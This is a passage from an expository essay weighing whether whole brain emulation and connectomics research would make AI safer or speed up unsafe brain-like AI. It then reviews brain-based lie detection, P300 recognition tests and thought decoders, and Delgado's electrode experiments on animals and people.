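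Eckersley and Sandberg also think the danger depends on computer security. If the owners of computers can control who uses them, emulation looks comparatively safe, because anyone who wants to run more copies has to pay for the processors. If thieves can easily take over other people's machines, a hostile state could secretly run an army of copied experts, or an emulation could spread itself. Eckersley and Sandberg favour openness if computers can be made secure, but think it may be dangerous otherwise. They lean towards thinking computers can be made secure, so they tentatively recommend open research and free software.

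That advice is about the dangers of emulation itself. An open project would also publish its intermediate results, which AI developers could use without completing an emulation.

### Bostrom's worry about brain-like AI

Bostrom expects that trying to build emulations would probably lead first to brain-like AI, which he calls neuromorphic. Its developers would need to understand only enough of the brain to make something that learns well, whereas an emulation must also reproduce a person's character and memories. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* reports that he considers neuromorphic AI less safe than other kinds. It could have the brain's ability to learn without a human's concern for others, and it would be hard to predict if engineers had copied parts they only half understood.

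Even if emulation came first, someone might later build a more capable AI, in which case humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. Suppose going straight to advanced AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, while emulation carries 10%. If the emulations helped to cut the risk from later AI to 12%, the total risk would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.88, or about 21%, slightly higher than the 20% from going straight to AI. If they helped to cut it to 10%, the total would be 19%.

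Emulations could help make AI safer. They would think faster than biological people, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over those trying to control it. The group that developed emulations first might also gain a long enough lead to build AI without rushing. Bostrom concludes that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but its effect on the total risk is unclear. He thinks emulation is more attractive to people who doubt that humans can work out how to control AI, and less attractive to those who worry about brain-like AI.

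Participants in a 2011 workshop on AI strategy opposed speeding up emulation, mainly because they thought doing so would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner and leave less time to prepare.

### The argument from partial emulations

Benson-Tilsen turns Bostrom's worry into a general case against emulation research. He argues that researchers cannot emulate a whole brain without first producing many partial brain emulations. A partial brain emulation is a working model of some part or function of a brain, or the knowledge needed to build one. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count. He believes that solving the whole problem would be very good for humanity, but that solving between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad.

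He expects partial success because some features of the brain are much harder to copy than others. A neuron's fast electrical signals are easier to model than the slow changes in gene activity that affect how it learns. Circuits that repeat throughout the brain are easier to study than those that occur only once. A project might therefore be able to copy several of the mechanisms behind human intelligence years before it could copy the rest.

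AI developers would then have a strong incentive to use whatever worked. They have more money than emulation researchers and more experience in turning ideas into capable systems. Flourish is already looking for the brain's core algorithm. Benson-Tilsen thinks some AI safety research set a precedent by accelerating AI without solving alignment. He does not rely on neuroscience's past influence on AI, which he thinks was small because brain research had not progressed far enough.

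He also worries about using machine learning to fill gaps in knowledge of the brain. If researchers knew a neuron's wiring but not how its synapses change over several hours, they could train a network to supply the missing behaviour, adjusting it until the whole model performed well. But many learning rules would perform well, and few are the ones people have. The model might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then gradually become less like one. Each trained component would weaken the reason to expect the model to have human values, and AI developers could use the same technique to make a partial emulation more powerful.

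This criticism applies to only part of Zanichelli and colleagues' plan, which relies mainly on inferring from neurons' structure and molecules how they behave. Benson-Tilsen replies that the main experiment they cite shows only that a synapse's size predicts its strength, which is far from a complete account of how a neuron changes over days.

### Attempts to avoid the leak

A project could in theory keep its partial results secret until it had a complete emulation. Benson-Tilsen considers this implausible for such a large, long project, because staff would leave and even knowing that something is possible helps competitors.

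Researchers might instead try to copy the brain without understanding it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks this is impractical. He compares it to running the 1972 video game *Pong* by simulating every transistor in the original machine. Even the fastest modern computer could not do that in real time, but a programmer who understands the game can easily recreate it. If he is right, copying the brain requires understanding its algorithms, and anyone who understands them can also build brain-like AI.

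A third approach would copy only the fast electrical activity and leave out the slower processes of learning. Such a copy could not form lasting memories or develop new ideas. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's post suggests that many short-lived copies could still be useful if each divided its task into smaller questions and passed them to other copies. Benson-Tilsen asks in reply what copies that last 30 seconds could do that current AI cannot.

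Another reader would emulate animals first, since an emulated mouse is unlikely to take over the world. Benson-Tilsen worries that someone else could enlarge the emulated mouse's cortex and train it for other purposes. The same reader doubts that copying neurons would reveal how intelligence works, because researchers can already see every number inside a language model and still have no theory of how it thinks. But this offers limited reassurance, because developers don't need a theory to train a copied component.

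The same reader argues that AI companies are advancing quickly anyway, so leaks from brain research hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen answers that an emulation could rescue humanity only if it had important abilities that AI lacked. Those abilities would exist in a computer before the emulation was finished, and AI developers could take them. This is a good reply to anyone who expects emulations to outthink AI, but a weaker one to someone who wants emulations because they are trustworthy, since a partial copy might then contain nothing AI developers need.

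### How much emulation research would speed up AI

Benson-Tilsen's argument concerns projects that make serious progress, but the average project may make too little to matter. An appendix to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, written mostly by the AI model Claude, estimates that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million spent on emulation would equal about 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so the investment would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days.

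The appendix also considers a rare breakthrough. If neuroscience had a 20% chance each decade of producing a discovery that advanced AI by five years, its expected contribution would be one year per decade, or 10%. Combining this with a higher estimate of the investment's share raises the acceleration to about four days. These rough figures assume that emulation research is as likely as other neuroscience to help AI. Benson-Tilsen would dispute that assumption, because he thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce partial emulations soon, while emulation projects aim directly at them.

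He allows several exceptions to his own conclusion:

- Emulation might prove easy enough to go almost directly from no useful model to a complete one.
- A copy of the brain's electrical activity alone might be both easy to build and useful.
- Flourish or another group might already have discovered the dangerous algorithms without yet having built a dangerous AI, so that an emulation project would add little risk and might be worth racing to finish.
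- AI developers might find partial emulations harder to use than he expects.
- Connectomics might help on balance, provided it does not reveal how the brain learns.

He believes the last of these only "a little bit". It is also where Byrnes disagrees with him.

### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain's drives

Byrnes shares Benson-Tilsen's general concern about projects that aim at whole brain emulation. He thinks emulation is very unlikely to come before other AGI, even with dedicated funding, because people who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could build brain-like AI sooner. But he supports connectomics, which he thinks would reveal much more about human motives than about human intelligence.

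His case depends on dividing the brain into two kinds of system. He believes that the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and thalamus run large-scale learning algorithms. These regions acquire knowledge and skills during a person's life. The hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the Steering Subsystem, contain circuits that evolution largely built in. These circuits produce hunger, fear and, he thinks, the social drives behind loneliness and compassion.

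In temporal-difference learning terms, the drives supply the reward, r, which the learning systems use to improve their predictions. Neuroscientists interested in AI have mostly studied how the brain learns from reward signals, while Byrnes wants to know how the brain calculates them. He asks, for example, what makes comforting a friend rewarding and whether engineers could give an AI a similar drive.

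He wants researchers to answer that question before they discover how the cortex learns, ideally long before. If researchers understand the cortex first, developers could build powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Understanding the drives first would give developers at least some idea of which drives to build in. He fears research is proceeding in the wrong order, because nearly all the best neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the learning systems.

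Connectomics could help correct this because the two systems are organised differently. Byrnes thinks the cortex uses roughly the same learning algorithm throughout. Thousands of studies have already examined its repeated circuits, and researchers have mapped a cubic millimetre of it in a mouse. A larger map would mostly record what the animal had learned, much as a language model's weights record the results of training but not the training program.

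The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain a few thousand groups of neurons with different functions. In the discussion of Benson-Tilsen's post, Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterise about ten of these groups each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map could show which groups are connected and which deserve closer study, though it would not by itself identify the circuit for compassion. Byrnes would prefer a human map, because human social drives may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

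He also thinks that if a complete human connectome already existed when scientists worked out how the brain learns, emulation might arrive soon after brain-like AI instead of many years later. A connectome would still lack information that an emulation needs, so he treats this as a possible benefit, not the main reason to make a connectome.

### Objections to separating drives from learning

A map of a whole brain includes its cortex, and once the map is public, its makers cannot control which part people study. Benson-Tilsen accepts that existing data on the mouse cortex may contain most of what AI developers could use. However, the human cortex might differ enough to suggest new ideas. A project could reduce this risk by mapping only the hypothalamus and brainstem, but the methods it developed would work on the cortex too.

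The wiring also reveals less about the regions Byrnes cares about most, because drives such as hunger depend heavily on neuropeptides, which most connectomes omit. Byrnes recognises this and hopes that future maps will also record neuropeptides and their receptors. E11 Bio's methods might make that possible.

Benson-Tilsen thinks work on an AI's rewards is probably safe but unlikely to solve alignment, because it doesn't address what happens to an intelligent mind's values when it changes itself. A drive that makes an AI kind today might not survive once the AI redesigns its own reasoning. He argues that researchers can't understand this without studying the core of intelligence, and that what they learned would also speed up AGI.

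Byrnes replies that this standard is too high. Each generation hands the world to its children without being able to predict or control what they will do, and hopes they have good dispositions. He thinks an AI with a good disposition would be enough. Benson-Tilsen answers that children share human values because they are human, whereas engineers would have to create those values in an artificial mind. Successfully copying human drives into an AI would narrow this difference but not remove it.

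The two also disagree about how far to trust claims that a project will speed up AI a little but make it much safer. Many researchers have made such claims, and both men think the results were often bad. Benson-Tilsen concludes that funders usually can't tell good proposals from bad ones and should be very reluctant to support any of them. He compares the problem to a used car lot that probably contains a good deal, but where no buyer can identify it. Byrnes thinks this goes too far, and that funders should demand strong evidence but still judge each proposal on its merits.

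### If language models do not plateau

The timing of Byrnes's plan depends on his view of language models. In 2023 he expected that neither they nor their successors would radically transform the world, which would leave room for a later kind of AI that learned more like a brain. In the recent discussion he still distinguishes applying existing knowledge, which language models excel at, from working out something new, which he thinks requires the cortex's learning algorithm.

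That distinction looks weaker now that language models have solved open problems in mathematics. Leading AI companies also believe they could be close to automating AI research, according to a statement published by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Its signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The statement is hard to dismiss as advertising, even though companies benefit from making their products sound powerful, because the signatories ask for government help in pacing the technology.

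If language models or their descendants become AGI, much of Byrnes's argument is less urgent. A leaked cortical algorithm would do less harm because developers would not need it, and a map of human drives would probably arrive too late to affect the first AGI. His project would aim for a basic human connectome around 2040 or 2050, so it makes most sense if AGI is more than 20 years away. Byrnes thinks there is a substantial chance of that, though less than 50%.

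The case for whole emulations has the same problem. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that even a superintelligent AI would need about a year or more to produce one, because technicians would have to grow and test neurons, check the method on mice and then scan a human brain. Meanwhile, companies would keep improving their AI unless governments stopped them. On this analysis, emulations could matter to the transition only if countries agreed to a moratorium and kept it in place long enough.

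### A worked example

A simple calculation can show why people who agree on most of these points still reach opposite conclusions:

Net benefit = (P_full × B) − (P_partial × H)

P_full is the chance that a research programme produces a full emulation in time to help, and B is how much that emulation would reduce existential risk. P_partial is the chance that the programme produces only partial emulations, and H is how much they would increase the risk. The values below are illustrative, and B and H are in percentage points.

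| | P_full | B | P_partial | H | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial results help AI developers a lot | 2% | 30 | 40% | 3 | −0.6 |
| Partial results help them little | 2% | 30 | 40% | 0.5 | +0.4 |

In both cases, the expected benefit of full success is 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 points. The expected harm from partial success is 0.40 × 3, or 1.2 points, in the first case and 0.40 × 0.5, or 0.2 points, in the second. Harm and benefit cancel out when H is 1.5 points, a twentieth of the benefit of a full emulation, because partial success is 20 times as likely as full success.

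Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree mainly about H. Both think a full emulation would be valuable and is unlikely to arrive first. Benson-Tilsen expects almost any substantial partial result to help AI developers. Byrnes thinks that depends on the result, and that a wiring map would reveal little new about learning but a lot about drives. He might therefore set H below zero for connectomics, which would make even an unfinished programme worthwhile.

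Estimates for a specific investment also depend on small harms. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* gives a 1% chance that emulations would be useful and the world would also agree to a moratorium. It assumes that having emulations before the moratorium collapsed would then cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, and that spending $100 million now would raise the chance of having them in time by 0.3 percentage points. Multiplying these numbers gives a reduction in risk of 3 in a million.

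The same $100 million would bring AGI about 0.8 days closer, according to the analysis. If each extra year of preparation reduced existential risk by one percentage point, losing 0.8 days would raise that risk by about 22 in a million, seven times the hoped-for benefit. The benefit would exceed this harm only if a year of preparation reduced the risk by less than about 0.14 points. Both effects are tiny and the inputs are guesses, but the comparison shows that even a very small acceleration of AI can outweigh the benefit. The comparison leaves out anything brain maps might teach researchers about human drives, which is Byrnes's main reason for wanting them.

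## Detecting lies and reading thoughts from brain activity

Brain recordings contain information about the people they come from, and can also be used to train AI. Researchers have tried to use them to find out whether someone is lying, whether they recognise something, and what they are thinking. These tests use different recordings and fail in different ways, so progress on one is weak evidence of progress on the others, although news reports often call them all mind reading.

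| Task | Usual recording | What the analyst or program compares | Typical laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting lies | fMRI | Activity during suspected lies and during answers known to be true | Volunteers lie about a number, a card or a payment |
| Detecting recognition | EEG | The response to a secret detail and the responses to similar, irrelevant ones | Volunteers commit a mock crime or learn a secret |
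| Decoding thoughts | fMRI, magnetoencephalography (MEG) or implants | The recording and the patterns a model expects for many possible words | Volunteers hear, imagine or type sentences that the researchers know |

MEG detects the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce. It is as fast as EEG and gives a less blurred picture, but it usually requires a large machine in a shielded room.

### Lie detection with fMRI

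People who rely on their own judgement can tell lies from truth only about 54% of the time, according to *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements*, so even a mediocre test could be an improvement. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes the theory behind fMRI lie detection, which is that the truth comes to mind first and a liar has to suppress it. This conflict should change the blood flow in some parts of the brain, so analysts compare scans taken during lies with scans taken during honest answers. In some laboratory experiments, programs trained on such scans identified lies with more than 90% accuracy.

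In 2016 Daniel Langleben and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a study comparing fMRI with the polygraph, which records signs of arousal such as sweating, breathing and blood pressure. Each of 28 volunteers secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8, then answered "no" when asked about every number, so one answer was a lie. They took both tests, two hours apart. Three experts tried to identify each hidden number from the fMRI scans, and three others tried from the polygraph charts. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. A majority of the fMRI experts chose the right number for 24 of the 28 people (86%), and a majority of the polygraph experts did so for 20 (71%). In the 17 cases where both majorities chose the same number, they were always right.

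The experiment can't show how often an fMRI test would wrongly identify an honest person as lying, because every volunteer was hiding a number and the experts only had to pick the most suspicious answer. The volunteers also had little to fear from being caught, which may have put the polygraph at a disadvantage. No Lie MRI, a company founded to sell fMRI lie tests, paid for part of the research.

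Simple tricks can defeat such a test. In 2011 Giorgio Ganis and colleagues scanned volunteers who were concealing their date of birth, and identified every one of them from activity in the front of the brain. They then taught the volunteers to make a tiny, hidden movement of a finger or toe whenever certain irrelevant dates appeared, which gave those dates a meaning too. Accuracy fell to 33%. Even without training, an uncooperative person can ruin the measurement by moving vigorously in the scanner, as Frankel, Cabrera and colleagues (2017) note in *Nine Areas of Neuroethical Importance*, although an examiner would notice.

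### Whether the signal comes from lying

A program can also detect lies by picking up something that tends to accompany them. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds* by scanning 33 people as they played two games. In both, the volunteer saw two ways of dividing money with another player, such as $10 for the volunteer and $7 for the other player, or the reverse. The other player had to choose between them without seeing the amounts. In the first game, the volunteer told the other player which option would earn them more, and could lie. In the second, the volunteer said only which option they themselves preferred, so the message could be selfish but not false.

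The researchers trained a program on the first game, leaving out one person each time. In 79% of cases, the program correctly identified which of two averaged scans from that person came from lying. It was much worse at judging single decisions. When the researchers compared a random lie with a random honest message, the program gave the lie the higher score only 57% of the time, against 50% by chance.

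The same program identified selfish choices in the second game about 70% of the time, although nobody was lying. It could not distinguish lies from selfish but honest messages. Lee and colleagues then retrained it with the added requirement that it perform no better than chance on the second game. The new version could distinguish lying from selfishness. Some frontal regions still contributed to this, but the primary visual cortex no longer did. This suggests that lying has some signal of its own, at least in this game. However, the correction removes only what the two games have in common, so the program might still be detecting guilt about lying, and an innocent suspect could feel guilty for other reasons.

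*Neural mechanisms of deception in a social context* (Zheltyakova, Kireev and colleagues, 2020) found that, in a similar game, several brain regions became more active when people set out to mislead an opponent, even by telling the truth. A test that detected the intention to mislead would be more useful than one that detected only false statements. But one of these regions also helps people work out what others are thinking, so it might also be active in an honest person who is trying to work out what an interrogator thinks.

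Experienced liars may be harder to catch. *Lie Detection Using fNIRS Monitoring of Inhibition-Related Brain Regions* describes an experiment on 32 people that measured blood oxygen by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. Activity in regions involved in self-control distinguished honest people from occasional liars but not from frequent ones. Self-control also seems to help habitual cheats to be honest and habitually honest people to cheat. If so, a test that treats self-control as a sign of lying would be systematically wrong about some people, and repeating the test would not help.

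US courts have rejected fMRI lie-detection evidence. The MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection* describes two rulings from 2012. In one, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of such evidence from a fraud trial. In the other, a Maryland judge refused to admit a scan that might have helped a murder defendant, because scientists did not generally accept the method. Frankel and colleagues point out that intelligence agencies could set a lower standard, since they may want information more than a conviction.

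### Recognition and the P300

Recognition tests avoid the problem of defining a lie. The best-known version uses the P300, a rise in voltage on the scalp that begins roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices something rare and meaningful. Suppose a burglar stole a bracelet and the police kept this secret. An examiner repeatedly shows a suspect the word "bracelet", called the probe, mixed with irrelevant words such as "watch", "ring" and "necklace". The burglar should recognise the stolen item and produce a larger P300 to it than to the other words, whereas an innocent person has no reason to respond to it differently.

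One response is too small to see among the brain's other electrical activity, so the examiner averages dozens of them. A computer repeatedly draws random samples of the trials and checks how often the average response to the probe exceeds the average response to the irrelevant words. If the response to the probe is larger in, for example, 90% of the samples, the examiner concludes that the suspect recognises the bracelet. The suspect usually also has to press a special button for one other word, the target, so that the examiner can check whether they are paying attention.

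The design gives innocent people some protection. If there are six equally plausible items, an innocent person has a one in six chance of responding most strongly to the probe. With five separate details from the crime, the chance of this happening for all five is (1/6)⁵, or 1 in 7,776. That calculation assumes that innocent suspects don't know any of the details, but a witness would recognise them, and so would someone who had heard them from a detective. The test could also miss the burglar, who might not recognise the details after a hurried crime in the dark.

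*Historical Techniques of Lie Detection* traces the method, which its promoters call brain fingerprinting, to Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin. In their early experiment, 20 people learned the details of an imaginary spying mission. The researchers tested each person once on that mission and once on another they knew nothing about. They classified 35 of the 40 results correctly and called the other five inconclusive. These results are impressive, but the volunteers had rehearsed the details shortly beforehand and had no training in how to beat the test.

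People can quickly learn to beat the P300 test. According to *Subliminal Salience Search Illustrated*, the main method is to make the irrelevant items seem important, for example by imagining that the experimenter is hitting you whenever one appears. The P300 response to these items then grows until it matches the response to the probe. When Peter Rosenfeld and colleagues taught people a similar set of secret responses in 2004, the detection rate fell from 82% to 18% in a test with six crime details, and from 92% to 50% in a test with one. Slow button presses gave some people away at first, but not after they had practised.

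Rosenfeld's group later developed a more resistant version, the complex trial protocol. The suspect first sees a probe or an irrelevant item and acknowledges it, then decides whether a second item is a target. Separating the two tasks leaves more attention for the probe, which makes its P300 larger. *The effect of mental countermeasures* reports that this version has withstood several kinds of countermeasure.

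Bowman, Filetti and colleagues (2014), in *Countering Countermeasures*, took another approach and showed items so quickly that people could barely see them. People still notice important items, such as their real name, but miss the others, so a suspect has little chance to attach a false meaning to those. Names are an unusually easy case, however, because people notice their own name almost anywhere. A suspect may not notice the colour of a getaway car when it is shown this quickly.

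### Recognition tests in police work

Japanese police give several thousand concealed information tests a year, but they record sweating, breathing and heart rate instead of brain activity. In the United States, Farwell tested Terry Harrington, an Iowa man convicted of murder, and a judge considered the results in 2001. The state's supreme court overturned the conviction two years later for other reasons.

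India went further in 2008, when a court in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of poisoning her former fiancé with arsenic, partly on the evidence of an EEG test. *Can you read the brain to detect a lie?* recounts the case. Sharma, who denied the crime, sat in silence wearing electrodes while investigators read out first-person statements about the murder, and software analysed her brain activity for signs that she remembered doing what they described. This test, called brain electrical oscillation signature profiling, differs from a standard P300 test. Its inventor claimed that it could distinguish taking part in an event from merely knowing about it, but independent researchers had not confirmed this. Making that distinction is much harder than detecting recognition, because a suspect who has heard the accusation many times will have imagined the events too.

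A higher court later suspended Sharma's sentence and released her on bail. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing suspects to take such tests violates their right not to incriminate themselves. Results from a voluntary test are not admissible on their own, but courts may accept evidence that police find with its help. Indian investigators still use the test on suspects who consent.

### Why most of the people flagged may be honest

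Even an accurate test can be nearly useless for screening large groups. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 people, of whom 100 are lying, and the test is right 90% of the time about liars and truth-tellers alike. It flags 90 of the liars and 990 of the 9,900 truth-tellers, so only about 8% of the 1,080 people flagged are liars.

The general formula, where p is the proportion of people who are lying, is

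P(liar | flagged) = 0.9p / [0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)]

Suppose a test correctly identifies 90% of liars and 90% of honest people. If half the people tested are lying, 90% of those it flags are liars. If only 1% are lying, that share falls to 8.3%. The same device could therefore be informative about a suspect whom other evidence already implicates, but misleading about an employee chosen at random. To raise the share to half when 100 of 10,000 people are lying, the test could wrongly flag only 90 of the 9,900 honest people, an error rate of 0.9%.

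The US National Research Council used a similar calculation in 2003 to criticise polygraph screening at government laboratories. It imagined 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. A polygraph sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also wrongly flag about 1,600 loyal employees.

Retesting everyone who was flagged would help if the errors were random. In the first example, 81 liars and 99 honest people would fail both tests, so 45% of those who failed twice would be liars. But errors caused by a person's character or habits would recur. If a program mistakes selfishness for lying, the same selfish but honest people will keep failing.

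The test is more useful for clearing people, since only 10 of the 8,920 who pass the first test are liars. An agency could use it to decide whom to investigate further, if it treated a failed test as only a weak reason for suspicion. But an employer or government could still dismiss or imprison everyone who fails.

### Decoding words from outside the skull

A thought decoder has to choose among thousands of words, rather than between two answers as a lie detector does. Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published the best-known fMRI version in 2023. Three volunteers each spent 16 hours in a scanner listening to stories, and the researchers used the scans to fit an encoding model for each person. To decode a new scan, the program used a language model to propose several continuations of a sentence. The encoding model predicted the brain activity that each would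 produce, and the program kept those whose predictions best matched the scan.

The decoder often recovered the gist of a story, and sometimes its exact words. It also worked to some extent when the volunteers silently told themselves a story or watched a film without sound. One fMRI image can reflect more than 20 spoken words, so the decoder needs a language model to fill in the details.

Tang's team also tested whether an unwilling person could defeat the decoder. A decoder trained on other people's scans performed barely above chance, so at that time reading someone's thoughts this way required many hours of that person's cooperation. Volunteers who had already trained a decoder could still disrupt it by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. The researchers warned that later decoders might overcome these obstacles, and that someone could misuse an inaccurate one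 by pretending its output was reliable.

In 2025 Tomoyasu Horikawa of the Japanese company NTT published a method called mind captioning. Six volunteers watched more than 2,000 short video clips in an fMRI scanner. Horikawa used a language model to turn the written caption of each clip into a list of numbers that represented its meaning, then trained a decoder to predict those numbers from the scans. To describe a new clip, the program started with no meaningful text and repeatedly replaced words, keeping the changes that brought the meaning closer to the decoder's prediction. Horikawa could use the resulting descriptions to identify the right clip out of 100 about half the time. When the volunteers recalled clips from memory, accuracy was up to about 40% for the best of them. This is evidence that a scanner can detect some of what a person is remembering, at least when they are recalling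 it on request.

A decoder may produce a fluent sentence using little information from the brain, as the small Llama model did when it relied on predicting text instead of on its fMRI data. Timing can mislead researchers too. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) examined an influential MEG decoder of words that people hear. The decoder cut the recording into three-second windows, each starting at the beginning of a word, and processed all the windows in a sentence together. If the next word began 0.2 seconds later, the next window contained almost the same signal shifted by 0.2 seconds. The network could infer from the shift how long the first word had lasted, and predict that a very short one was "the" or "a".

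To find out how much this mattered, Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the brain recording with an artificial signal that contained no information about the words. Accuracy on the 50 most common words barely changed, from 22.3% to 22.0%. When they made the network process each real window separately, accuracy fell to 9.5%. They then built a better decoder by removing the shortcut, combining several responses to the same word and adding a language model. With five recordings of each word and a vocabulary of 92 words, it got 36.6% of words wrong. But it also received the starting time of every word, which nobody could supply for a private thought. It also decodes words that a person hears, which an interrogator would usually know already.

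This shortcut does not explain the results of Brain2Qwerty, Meta's decoder of typing. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) describes the first version, in which volunteers typed short Spanish sentences while MEG or EEG recorded their brain activity. The program decoded some sentences perfectly from MEG and sometimes corrected a volunteer's typing mistake, which shows how much its language model contributed. It did badly with EEG, which, unlike MEG, is cheap and portable.

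Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) reports that the second version got 61% of words right on average and 78% for the best volunteer. Nine people supplied about 22,000 sentences, and each spent 10 hours typing in the machine. As with TRIBE v2, accuracy rose only with the logarithm of the amount of data. The program depends heavily on activity related to moving the fingers, so a person who doesn't want it to work can stop typing.

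### Inner speech from implants

Implanted electrodes record much clearer signals. Scientific American's *New Brain Device Is First to Read Out Inner Speech* describes an experiment on four people who had difficulty speaking because of motor neurone disease or a stroke, and who already had sensors in their brains. As they imagined saying a sentence, a decoder displayed the words on a screen in real time. Earlier decoders of inner speech could handle only a few words, while this one had a dictionary of 125,000. At best, it got 74% of the words right.

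The researchers trained the decoder separately for each person, on words and sentences the participant had deliberately imagined saying. They also looked for thoughts that participants had not been asked to put into words. When people counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoder could pick up some of the numbers they were silently saying. When they answered open questions in their heads, such as one about a favourite quotation, the output was mostly nonsense. So some private speech reaches the part of the brain that these implants record, but the system cannot transcribe a person's stream of thought.

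The team tested two ways for users to keep their inner speech private. One was to train the decoder to ignore inner speech and respond only when a person actually tried to speak. The other was to have the user switch the decoder on by imagining saying a password, which the decoder recognised more than 98% of the time. Both protect users from accidental disclosure, but not from someone who controls the software and can remove the safeguard. For now, the need for brain surgery is a stronger protection than either method.

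### Larger datasets

Companies are trying to make decoders that work without surgery or long training. Conduit, a start-up in San Francisco, collected about 10,000 hours of recordings from thousands of people in six months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*. The company wants to decode the meaning of what people are about to say or type from their brain activity in the preceding seconds. Doing this reliably would be closer to reading thoughts than decoding speech that a person hears, but the size of the dataset doesn't show that Conduit can do it.

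Hemispheric, an Israeli company, has much more data but a different purpose. *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company trained a model on 250,000 hours of recordings from more than 100,000 people. Patients wear an EEG headset for 15 minutes while doing tasks on a phone, and the model checks the recording for signs of conditions such as depression and Alzheimer's disease. A short, noisy recording may be enough for a diagnosis because a diagnosis is a single fact about a person that can last for years, whereas the content of a sentence changes several times a second.

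### Whether a decoder can work on a stranger

Rafferty (2020), in *A new x-risk factor*, warned that states could use brain-computer interfaces to monitor what people think. Carl Shulman, a researcher associated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that reading complex thoughts would be very difficult because each brain develops its own way of representing them. The early stages of vision are easier to decode across people because the inputs are known and everyone's visual system processes them similarly, but there is no such common reference for one person's idea of justice or plan to leave the country.

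Tang's first decoder supported this objection, since it hardly worked on anyone whose scans were not in its training data. But in 2025, Tang and Alexander Huth found a way to transfer a decoder between people. They showed the same stories or silent films to a new volunteer and to people who had already trained a decoder, then used the scans to learn how one person's brain activity corresponded to another's. This reduced the new volunteer's training from 16 hours to about one. The transferred decoder was less accurate than one trained on the new person, but it could recover the gist of some stories. The films are the more worrying part of the result, because watching them doesn't require a person to understand or produce language.

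Adding more people to the training data may further reduce the need for individual training. A developer of Conduit's project wrote in an online discussion that its models began to work on new users only after the dataset included more than 500 people. Other methods still need training on each user. The University of Florida's *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes an EEG system that recognises single letters as people imagine writing them, and its next goals include making the system work on new users with little recalibration.

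Methods for detecting simple mental states already work better on new people than methods for decoding sentences. The program that Lee and colleagues tested needed no training scans from the person it was used on, even if much of what it detected was selfishness. P300 tests also work without a model of the individual, because they compare each person's responses with one another. Shulman's objection is therefore weaker against a test for recognition or a strong emotional reaction than against a device that transcribes thoughts.

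The transfer experiments weaken it for thoughts too, but only for thoughts that researchers can prompt. To match two brains, researchers need to know what both people were seeing or hearing. They can't play a secret plan to volunteers and record the response, so a decoder for such thoughts would have to rely on what it had learned from stories and films.

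## Changing behaviour by acting on the brain

In 2017 a group of 27 neuroscientists, ethicists and AI engineers warned that science was moving towards directly manipulating the brain mechanisms behind intentions, emotions and decisions (Cussins, 2017, *Developing Ethical Priorities for Neurotechnologies and AI*). Such manipulation would matter most for existential risk if it could change what large numbers of people want, for years, without their consent. Several existing methods change behaviour, but none comes close to doing that.

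### Implanted electrodes

José Delgado, a physiologist at Yale University, ran the best-known experiments on controlling behaviour with electrodes. Starting in the early 1950s, he implanted them in cats, monkeys, bulls and about 25 people, most of whom had epilepsy or schizophrenia that had not responded to other treatment. *The Forgotten Era of Brain Chips* (Horgan, 2005) describes a patient who clenched a fist when Delgado stimulated the motor cortex, even while trying not to. Another turned his head from side to side and insisted that he was looking for his slippers. Stimulating regions involved in emotion could cause fear, rage or euphoria. One woman who was calmly playing a guitar flew into a rage and smashed it against a wall.

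An electrode can trigger a movement or a strong emotion, and the person may mistake the result for their own choice. But the effects differed between patients and sometimes changed in the same patient, which is partly why Delgado limited his work on people. He also said that stimulation could increase or decrease aggression but could not direct it at a chosen target.

In his most famous demonstration, at a Spanish ranch in the early 1960s, Delgado stopped a charging bull a few metres away from him by pressing a button. He believed he had suppressed its aggression. Marzullo (2017), in *The Missing Manuscript of Dr. Jose Delgado's Radio Controlled Bulls*, gives good reasons to doubt this, using Delgado's own detailed account for a bullfighting encyclopedia. The electrodes were in the caudate nucleus and thalamus, which help to control movement. In another bull, a current of 0.5 milliamps in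 the caudate turned the animal's head to one side, and 0.7 milliamps made it spin in a circle. The charging bull may have been just as aggressive but unable to run, and it charged again as soon as Delgado switched off the current.

Delgado reported that repeated stimulation left the bulls less dangerous for several minutes, but he published no measurements of their behaviour, and apparently nobody examined their brains to check where the electrodes were. He also tried and failed to make docile bulls aggressive.

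An experiment on a chimpanzee named Paddy came closer to changing the brain's own patterns of activity. Delgado's implant detected a particular signal from her amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, and each time stimulated another region to cause an unpleasant sensation. The signal became 50% less frequent within two hours and 99% less frequent within six days. Nobody knew what the signal meant to Paddy, and the implant seems to have suppressed much else too, as she became quieter, less attentive and less motivated.

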